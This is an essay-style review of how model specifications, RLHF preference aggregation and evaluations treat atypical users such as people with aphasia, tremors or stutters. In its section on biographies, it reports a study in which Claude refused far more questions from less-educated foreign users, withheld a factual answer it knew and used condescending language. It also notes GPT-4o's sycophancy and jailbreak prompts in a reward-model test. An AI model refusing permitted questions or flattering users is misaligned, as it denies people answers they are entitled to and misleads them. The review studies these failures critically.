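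The same message can move from one category to another depending on how the model reads it. Suppose a man writing in his third language has been getting help with an essay, and he types, "Tonight I want to finish myself." He means that he will finish the essay on his own. If the model takes this as a suicide threat, it has misunderstood him, and the case belongs in the first category. But the model will handle the conversation as though it belonged in the third. Anyone who looks only at its mistaken refusal will see a cautious reply to a dangerous message, so the failure can look like the user's.

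Each category also describes what goes wrong in a single exchange, so none covers a difference in error rates between groups of users. For example, the model might misread people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, five times as often as it misreads other people. The categories would only record each misreading separately, under "misaligned goals".

### Mistaken instructions, letter and spirit

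OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". But it should not pursue goals the user hasn't stated or implied. If someone describes a quarrel with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague itself.

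One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the preferred answer depends on which users the writers had in mind. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI marks a plain "no" as a violation, because the user might be a parent with a child listening, and prefers a reply saying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. That reply would confuse an adult who grew up somewhere without a tooth fairy and wants to know what the phrase refers to. OpenAI departs from the most literal reading for the sake of a child who may not be there, and it could do the same for other users if it thought of them.

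The rules on mistakes also favor familiar cases. The model should typically ignore an instruction it suspects is mistaken, because such an instruction doesn't count as applicable. In a separate passage, OpenAI says that if the user might have forgotten a "not" or mistyped something, the model should lean toward asking before it takes any action that could have serious consequences. These rules seem to let the model correct minor mistakes without telling the user while expecting it to ask about serious ones.

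This works well for ordinary typing errors. But a correct instruction from someone with unusual needs can look like a mistake, because both usually depart from what people normally write. When the woman with POTS asks for twice the salt, the model might interpret this as a mistake for half. If it changes her recipe without telling her, she doesn't get what she clearly asked for. The safe way to apply the rule is to follow the instruction and mention the possible mistake, at least when following it does no serious harm.

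### "Delete photos Ann"

Consider a woman with aphasia who leaves out small words such as "of" and "from". She uses an assistant that can manage the photos on her phone. Her sister Ann appears in forty family pictures and also sends her dozens of joke pictures every week. She wants to get rid of the jokes, and types "Delete photos Ann". Under the 2025 rules, the model should handle this roughly as follows:

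1. It checks the authority of the message. This is a user's instruction, and nothing from OpenAI or the app developer conflicts with it, so the model should try to carry it out.
2. It checks for a mistake. The missing word is a little like the missing "not" in OpenAI's example, which is a reason for special care over side effects.
3. It looks for the intent. The words could mean photos of Ann or photos from Ann. If she wrote "photos Ben" last month and meant pictures that Ben had sent, that is evidence for the second reading.
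4. Without such evidence, it falls back on the average user. Most people who mention photos and a name probably mean photos of that person, and on this view a question might seem trivial.
5. It considers the side effects. Deleting photos may be impossible to undo, and OpenAI wants the model to avoid irreversible actions where it can and to ask when a misunderstanding would be costly.

Steps 4 and 5 conflict, but step 5 should take priority because the possible loss is so large. In a comparable example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the approved response is to offer to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. Here the model could show the woman two groups of pictures and ask which group to delete. She would get the right result even if the model knew nothing about aphasia.

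The form of the question also matters. To answer "Could you clarify what you mean?", she has to produce the word she has trouble producing, whereas she could choose between two pictures with a tap. The rules above cover when the model should ask, but not how to make the question easy to answer.

Suppose she types "Album photos Ann" because she wants to collect her sister's jokes. Making an album destroys nothing, so the fifth step no longer protects her. The model follows the fourth and makes an album of photos showing Ann's face. If it states its assumption, as OpenAI asks, she will at least see what went wrong, but she still has to find the words to correct it. The model is still just as likely to misread her. The rules protected her in the first case because deletion is dangerous, and they would have protected anyone in the same way.

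### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec several times over the following year. According to its release notes, the August 18, 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and guidance on handling false premises. Judging by its title, the section seems to extend a rule in the 2025 text that a model should say so when it can't carry out an instruction. That rule helps someone whose request is plainly beyond the model, but it doesn't help the woman with the album, because the model carried out a different instruction from hers.

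The larger revision came on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to exercise judgment in situations their specific instructions don't address. It reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The document also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

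Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The passages that matter most here changed as follows:

| Passage | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of authority | Root, system, developer, user, guideline | Essentially the same |
| Risk categories | Misaligned goals; execution errors; harmful instructions | Third-party manipulation; failures originating with GPT; harmful user or developer instructions |
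| Letter and spirit | Consider intent and context, guess safely or ask | Kept and extended |
| Controlling side effects | Root level | User level |
| Using context | Mentioned within other rules | Has its own subsection |
| Detailed style guidance | Included | Mostly gone |

None of this shows whether OpenAI kept the sentence about the average, reasonable human being. However a specification is worded, some assumption like this is hard to avoid, because when a new user sends a first message, the model has no history with them and can only go by what people usually mean.

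The new risk categories group misunderstandings with execution errors as failures that originate with GPT. This makes it even clearer that OpenAI regards a misread request as the model's failure, but it loses the distinction between the two kinds of error. Mowshowitz would have kept that distinction, which is useful for atypical users because a model that misreads "photos Ann" needs a different fix from one that reads it correctly and then deletes the wrong folder.

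The longer discussion of letter and spirit addresses the danger of guessing. OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in cases that its users did not anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible readings, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. Covering both readings could help the woman with the album, since the model could make two.

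The "consider context carefully" subsection helps her more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as explaining how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to information about the user without generalizing too far, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. So if the woman has used "photos" plus a name to mean "photos from" several times before, the model now has clearer grounds to interpret her message by her own habits instead of the average person's.

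This only works if the model has the right person's history. If someone turns memory off for privacy, the model treats them as an average user again, and it does the same with a care home resident who shares a tablet with six others. OpenAI also wants the model to use context silently or naturally when possible, which is pleasant when the inference is right. But if the model wrongly infers a language impairment and simplifies its answers without saying so, the user may never find out why the answers changed.

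Moving the rule on side effects from root to user level could weaken the protection in the deletion case. Mowshowitz reports the AI model Opus's view that the move makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That may be right about users, but under the 2025 levels, which have stayed essentially the same, app developers can also explicitly override user-level principles. A company that wants its photo app to feel fast could apparently now tell the model to delete without checking, and most of its customers might like that.

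Two of the new defaults may also affect atypical users. One is to support human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The other is to follow relevant social norms. Its effect will depend largely on whose norms count as relevant, just as much depended on whose recordings set the norm for dictation. Examples could clarify some of this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. "Album photos Ann" is a difficult case because the rules against needless questions and against unfounded guesses both apply.

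### Bugs and features

OpenAI gives transparency as one of its main reasons for publishing the Model Spec. In a March 2026 post, it argued that people can more easily tell a bug from a feature when the intended behavior is public. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about the first draft. He thought that even a bad specification, if public, lets outsiders see whether a response is intended and whether the company has met its own standard.

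A written specification has helped identify a model's behavior as a fault at least once. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, flatter its users excessively. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, quotes OpenAI's admission that sycophancy is "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages". Because of that line, everyone could agree that the model had a bug, whereas OpenAI could otherwise have defended the flattery as a friendlier personality.

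The same test gives less satisfying results for the users in this section. If the model deletes the forty family photos of Ann without checking, that is a bug under the 2025 rules on side effects. If it makes the wrong album because it assumed an average user, it has followed the document, so the result is arguably a feature. If a voice product cuts off a man who stammers, the failure may be neither a bug nor a feature. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, and a silence limit may well be part of the product. In that case the failure doesn't contradict the specification, but nobody has declared it intended either.

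OpenAI can still fix such problems, and its June 2025 release notes mention earlier work to make its voice mode interrupt people less. But users who want this fix have no published commitment to cite, and outside testers have no stated behavior to test against.

One could object that the general values cover everything, and I think that is partly right. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to be a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, and a model that makes the wrong album has surely not been faithful to the woman's intent. The 2026 version strengthens this argument, since faithfulness to intent is now its foundation and "care" includes attention to people's circumstances. But the general value leaves much more room for argument than the line about sycophancy did. OpenAI could reply that the model made a reasonable guess from three words, and we can't determine from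 the general value whether it did.

OpenAI acknowledges that real use contains a long tail of situations that no training process can cover, and that some appear only at scale. It finds gaps in the document partly through public feedback and problems it notices during development and testing. Many people will complain when a model flatters millions, but far fewer will get the wrong album because of aphasia, and they have to describe the problem in writing. When OpenAI hears of a mismatch between model and document, it may change either. For the album, the smallest useful change to the document would be to add an example in which a user regularly leaves out words and the model offers two readings to choose between, so that the wrong album would count as a bug.

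## How does learning from human feedback treat unusual people?

Developers also specify a model's behavior with data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks, then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anyone can read OpenAI's written assumption about the average, reasonable human being and object to it, but few users will ever see the similar assumptions about people in RLHF, which are built into the math of training.

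### What a 60% choice means

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects what people value with what they pick. In the standard rule, the probability of choosing an option rises with exp(β × value). For answers A and B:

P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

β stands for how reliably choices follow preferences. At β = 0 people choose by coin toss, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the answer they value more. Developers usually set β to one number for everyone, which assumes that all raters are equally reliable, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out.

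Rearranging the rule gives the difference in value that a set of choices implies:

value of A − value of B = ln[P(A) / (1 − P(A))] / β

Suppose a man picks A 60% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is about 0.4, so a developer who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of about 0.2 and wrongly concludes that he hardly cares. The man has a tremor, and the small, closely spaced buttons make him press the wrong one, so his true β is 0.4 and the gap is about 1.0. A typical user with the same gap would pick A 88% of the time.

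This matters when the developer weighs his preferences against other people's. If giving him A makes everyone else worse off by 0.5 in total, the trade looks bad on the first reading and good on the second.

Collecting more of the same choices won't correct the mistake. The rule contains only the product of β and the gap, so 2 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 1.0 both predict 60%. The developer could instead show him some pairs in which one answer is gibberish and count how often he picks the other. This relies on the safe assumption that he prefers sense to gibberish. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several studies that give each rater a separate β.

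Using the correct β would fix the developer's estimate of what this man wants, but each of his taps would still reveal little. With these numbers, measuring his preference as precisely as a typical user's would take about eleven times as many comparisons. Larger buttons would raise β itself.

Errors caused by a tremor may not follow the rule, which assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Suppose someone's finger lands on the wrong button 40% of the time, but they otherwise choose like a typical user. They will pick A about 58% of the time if the gap is 1 and 60% if it is 3, so their choices barely show how strongly they prefer A.

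Researchers in assistive robotics have worked on this problem for years because their users often can't avoid it. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a person might use a two-axis joystick to steer a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, and the system may need to learn that person's input habits. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) argues that a robot should respond to the command a user intended, since motor impairments make accidental commands more likely. In a user study for *I Know What You Meant* (2020), people taught a robot tasks such as dropping trash into a bin behind an obstacle, but could not fully demonstrate the motion they wanted. A standard learning method treated their limited demonstrations as what they preferred. A method that also estimated which motions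 they could demonstrate got closer to what they wanted.

### When 5% of raters look like noise

Now suppose that all raters are equally reliable but want different things. Of these raters, 95% prefer A nine times in ten and 5% prefer B nine times in ten. A then wins

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

or 86% of comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers A and picks B by mistake 14% of the time would produce the same total. If each rater makes only one comparison, nothing in the choices distinguishes the two populations, and the minority looks like noise. Training then pushes the main model toward the higher-scoring answer, so an 86% share of the choices can become nearly all of the output.

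Ten comparisons per rater would easily separate the two cases if the developer records who made them. A rater from the minority would have a 93% chance of picking B at least eight times out of ten, while a rater who picks B by mistake 14% of the time would have about a five in a million chance.

Even then, the developer has to interpret the result. If the reward model assigns one shared value to each answer and a separate β to each rater, the minority's β is the same size as the majority's but negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes raters with a reliability of zero or less as showing "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". The minority raters here would get this description because they want B, even though they are exactly as consistent as everyone else.

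Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that a reward model trained on pooled feedback can predict a minority's preferences poorly. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences and trained one reward model on all the choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than chance. They also proved that the minimum loss to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

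Pooling also hides how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units, including it adds 3.2 units per student on average but wins only 20% of comparisons.

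Each rater's income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but that the reward model never receives. They proved that when hidden context is present, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

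*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how well real users fare when a developer optimizes for the "mythical user" that the reward model represents, whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. If values run from 0 to 1, β is 4 and each user makes one comparison, the best possible method can guarantee only about 48% of the achievable average value. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, especially when training keeps the model close to its starting point, as it normally does. These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. But they weaken the usual defense of pooling, which is that it sacrifices a few people for the good of the average.

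### Preferences or mistakes?

The man with the tremor makes unexpected choices by accident, while the 5% who want B make theirs on purpose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could tell accidental choices from deliberate ones by behavior alone. They modeled a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases or mistakes. They assumed that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

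The observer still can't recover the split, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behavior. Take a woman who always picks the shorter of two answers. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants short answers and picks them competently.
- She wants long answers and unfailingly picks the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and picks short answers automatically.

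Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that preferring simplicity doesn't help. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of what she does. The true explanation may be that she likes detail but reading tires her, so she picks long answers less often than she would like. A preference for simplicity counts against that explanation because it takes more code to include how tired she gets and how much this changes her choices.

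They concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational. They compared this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

This is a formal version of the question of where to locate a failure. An observer can explain unusual behavior as a preference in the reward function or as a defect in the planner. Under the individual model of disability, it is a defect in the planner. The social model adds a third possible location, the environment, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows completely. Real developers don't have complete knowledge of the environment, and if their description of it leaves out the small buttons, they can only attribute the buttons' effect to the man.

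Even given the theorem, some assumptions are better than others. The developer could ask the woman why she picks short answers, or give the man larger buttons and see whether his 60% rises. Both methods only produce more behavior, so to learn from them the developer must assume that people usually mean what they say and that button size doesn't change what a person wants. Hardly anyone would dispute either assumption. Harder cases depend on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person, so how someone separates wants from mistakes also reflects the person judging.

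Horter and colleagues have a language model make this judgment by estimating how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced each choice. Their method then lowers β for choices that seem biased, so that they count for less. One test case is a famous puzzle about a woman called Linda, in which most people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even when three-quarters of the training choices were biased, the method produced models that preferred biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

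This works because the Linda puzzle has a correct answer under probability theory, but no theorem determines how long an answer should be. If the judge treated the woman's strong preference for short answers as a bias, it would reduce her influence exactly where she differs from other people. Horter and colleagues tested only questions with a designated right answer, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

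### Keeping the disagreement

Developers treated unusual raters as noise before RLHF existed. For years, they asked several people to label each item and kept the majority's answer. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) examined a dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity. If a rating of at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 counts as "toxic", two raters of the same comment disagree 36% of the time.

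Researchers now commonly treat such disagreement as information, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) draws a parallel between majority labels and the pooled rewards of RLHF. But as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes, a comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether the rater was thinking of personal taste or the public good. Disabled people often supply data but seldom label it, according to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026). People who stutter helped design that paper's guidelines for labeling stuttered speech. The writers of such guidelines decide, for example, whether to count "Th-Th-Thursday" as one word or three.

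Jury learning replaces the majority with a group that a developer chooses openly. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer fills twelve jury seats by specifying characteristics such as gender or race, and the system predicts the verdicts of many juries that fit the description.

On the scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual raters' answers were off by 0.90 on average, and jury learning's were off by 0.61. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. This is a good reason not to treat "people with aphasia" or "autistic users" as if each group had one opinion.

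Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries, and the 16 juries they analyzed changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagree about. The method did this without losing accuracy, and it predicted the average rating of ten people better than the standard classifier did. But a developer can only choose jurors by traits the dataset records, and this one recorded gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and religion, but not disability. Recording disability would mean storing sensitive facts about raters, and the person who picks the jury could still leave disabled people off it.

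Siththaranjan and colleagues took another approach, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests hidden context. They trained the model on a mixture of comparisons, half of which asked raters for the more helpful answer and half for the more harmless one. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixture, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves separately. The method had detected the hidden context without labels showing which half each comparison came from.

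They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The reward model from standard training on the mixture had scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Using the bottom 1% reduced this to 13%. This method predicted which answer raters found more helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for standard training, so ordinary users lost little.

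This kind of caution protects a small group from answers it would hate, but may not give the group an answer it needs if everyone else mildly dislikes that answer. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest score is −1 for including the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious chatbot leaves it out. If the developer counts a missed grant as a loss of 20 for the students who need it, the chatbot includes it under the same rule. Comparisons between answers show only the differences in their scores, so someone has to decide where zero is.

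### Training for the group served worst

A developer can also aim directly at the group with the lowest score. In max-min training, Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups by their choices and fit a reward model to each group. At every step, they then train the main model for whichever group it currently serves worst. They tested this with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model:

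| Training | Pair 1: larger / smaller group | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups 10:1 | 55% / 45% | 54% / 46% | 56% / 45% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56% / 52% | 54% / 54% | 56% / 53% |
| Max-min | 58% / 60% | 55% / 56% | 58% / 56% |

Max-min training helped both groups compared with the 10:1 model, and the smaller group gained 10 to 15 points. But the max-min runs seem to have used equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gained 2 to 8 points. Some pooled models trained on 2:1 or 6:1 mixtures served the larger group better than max-min did, by about one point at most. With 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

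*APPA* (2026) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards, with countries as the groups, and reported less encouraging results. Training for the worst-served group alone (max-min training) produced fairly equal scores but lowered the average. Even the worst-served group scored lower than it did under an adaptive weighting of all the groups. Max-min training also needs a common scale to decide who is worst off, which brings back the problem of where to set zero on that scale.

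Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, used a separate reward model for each group. Accuracy rose by 28 and 33 points for the two groups they call minorities and by 7 points for the majority. This was a small simulation with 60 artificial raters, 20 in each group. Because the groups were equal in size, it tests the effect of conflicting preferences better than the effect of a group being small. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the reward models.

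### Different answers for different people

Max-min training still produces one model that treats everyone alike, and any single answer may be bad for the group that the model serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

Research on pluralistic alignment treats disagreement as part of the goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, separates three aims. A model can present the range of views that people hold, follow a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a population would.

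The last of these, matching a population, could serve a minority badly. If 5% of people want B and the model gives everyone B 5% of the time, those who want B get A 95% of the time. Matching a population can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, one of which picks an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50%, so testers need to score each group separately. For a person who needs short answers, the second aim, following a particular perspective, is the useful one, but it depends on the model knowing about the need.

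In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that uses such knowledge. It gives different answers to users in different groups, allows the groups to overlap, and needs only one comparison per rater. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were the whole population and five others based on things like age and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the value of the best single mix of coffees for that group by the value the group actually got, so 1 is a good score and higher is worse.

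The worst-served group scored 1.08 on average under the new method (lower is better) and 1.28 under the method that Gölz and colleagues had found best for a population as a whole. Handing out the coffees at random scored 1.12, so training on everyone's pooled choices left that group worse off than no training. The new method beat the others in every group and in the whole population, so the average coffee drinker was no worse off under it.

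Coffee is a favorable case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The developer also has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, so users may have to disclose a disability to benefit. To get roughly the same guarantee, a group that makes up 0.5% of users needs twenty times as many raters overall as one that makes up 10%. The guarantee about value also assumes one β for everyone. In a group that includes people with and without tremors, a strong preference that appears in the data as 60% is still treated as weak.

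## What do evaluations show about atypical users, and what do they miss?

To test a trained model, someone has to choose the inputs, decide what counts as success and pick something to compare the result with. Each choice hides some failures. If every prompt is a tidy sentence in standard English, a model that misreads "Album photos Ann" can score as well as one that reads it correctly.

Many medical benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, but patients don't arrive with a list of possible diagnoses. When *Green Shielding* (2026) hid the answer options, accuracy fell by 22.2% on the MedQA exam and by 3.9% on MedXpertQA. Adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety, or rewriting the case in the first person, had smaller effects.

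### Models that do well until people use them

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

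| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms, while others were given a list that included the right condition and didn't pick it. The models were also inconsistent, giving opposite advice to two people who described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words.

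Bean and colleagues attribute the loss to the interaction between users and models, and their design mostly supports this. Random assignment let them show that these models were no more useful than ordinary sources, but they could not separate the users' share of the loss from the models', for the same reason that nobody could divide the 25 points of dictation error. The model working alone also had the whole scenario, whereas the model working with a person had only what that person typed. A model that asked about the missing symptoms might have done much better.

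These participants were members of the public acting out a scenario, and nobody had selected them for being unusual. So a test without users can give badly wrong results even for typical users.

### Typos, tone and formatting

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed how patients' messages were written but kept the medical facts the same. They started with 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on sex, and made nine versions of each. Simple scripts added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. A language model changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the message in "uncertain" or "colorful" language.

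Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. Another model read the answers and recorded whether each told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have something like a test. Since a model may change its advice even when it gets the same message twice, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation. These are some of the results for managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
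|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| All lowercase | +6.0 | +4.6 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so someone who checked only the average would have missed the problem. The extra mistakes in the right-hand column are dangerous because these patients needed more care than the model recommended. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

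In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 written cases, with AI agents playing the patients. The models' accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, whether they read the case as a single text or learned about it through conversation.

Gourabathina and colleagues blame changes in advice on the model, which they call brittle, but they don't claim that a particular edit will always shift the advice in the same direction. Their design supports blaming the model when the edits affect only spaces and capital letters, which carry no medical information. The support is weaker for changes in tone, because a doctor might reasonably respond differently to "I have chest pain" and "I think I might have some chest pain", so a change in advice is not always a mistake. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and models respond to such changes, cautions that reformatting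 a patient's account may hide or downplay clinical information.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares five models with physicians. Tone was associated with some shifts in the physicians' decisions, but the models' shifts were generally larger. On whether a patient should see a clinician, GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.3% at baseline and 73.6% with colorful language. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 2.4 points on average from changes in tone. The cases with altered tone came from only some of the baseline datasets, so part of these differences may come from the cases rather than the tone.

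Nobody in these experiments was actually anxious or writing in a third language. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to simulate people with limited English or little experience with technology. But a person with limited English may spell every word correctly and choose the wrong one. A model could pass every one of these tests and still delete the wrong pictures when someone writes "Delete photos Ann", which has no typos.

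### Different answers to the same question

Information about the user may also affect a model's answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each multiple-choice question. One biography described Alexei, who had little schooling, lived in a small Russian village, and liked fishing and old cars. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions.

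Some of their biographies differed in several ways at once, but in one experiment they changed only the education level and kept the person's hobbies and other details the same. These are the scores on the science questions:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
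| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text alone may have caused the drop.

Refusals also counted against a model's score. Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no user biography. It would not tell a less educated Russian user which bombs release much of their energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Without the biography, it answered "nuclear", so it evidently had the information and withheld it from that user.

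Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of the Claude responses to less educated users that they checked, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of their examples look more like imitation than condescension. When asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," apparently treating the user's biography as a role to play. Imitating the user is still a failure, but a developer would fix it differently from condescension.

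The researchers blame the models, and suggest that biased training data and human raters may have contributed. Their matched biographies show that a description of the user can change the answer, but the researchers didn't vary the training, so they couldn't test their explanation. They also acknowledge that most of the biographies came from a language model and may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography. The closest ordinary equivalent is a memory feature, which could help a model understand "photos Ann" but could also lead it to withhold an answer.

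The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) asked two models to predict harmful effects of drugs for users with 25 different social backgrounds. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was more accurate for people with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates and people with private insurance. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that most of this research concerns gender and race, and only a handful of studies look at traits such as age, nationality or disability.

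### Stammered and slurred speech

Speech researchers can test the system more directly by playing the same recording to two programs. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. Many wanted to use speech recognition but said it cut them off or misunderstood them. Another 91 people who stutter then recorded commands and dictation for a consumer speech system.

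The researchers changed how the system detected the end of speech and how it handled repeated sounds and words. After these changes, the system cut people off 79.1% less often, and its word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. These figures are close to the invented ones for systems A and B.

Lea and colleagues blame the system. Their study has the strongest design in this section for showing what a developer can fix, because the speakers did not change between the two results, so the improvement must have come from the program.

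Google researchers collected at least 300 short phrases from each of 432 people with disordered speech. Many had dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred or hard to follow. The researchers trained a separate speech recognizer for each person, and reported in 2021 that these recognizers transcribed the phrases more accurately than expert human listeners did. This shows that the speech is not simply unintelligible. But short phrases are easier to transcribe than conversation, and someone who tires quickly may find it hard to record 300 of them.

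Word error rate can also hide serious failures. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested, and somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia, which it linked to long pauses. If Whisper added an eight-word threat to an otherwise perfect 1,000-word transcript, the error rate would be 0.8%, which most testers would consider excellent.

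Deaf people who read captions often find missing punctuation more troublesome than spelling mistakes. But testers usually remove punctuation before they count errors for this score, so "Don't stop" and "Don't. Stop." count as the same transcript.

### Real conversations with a career chatbot

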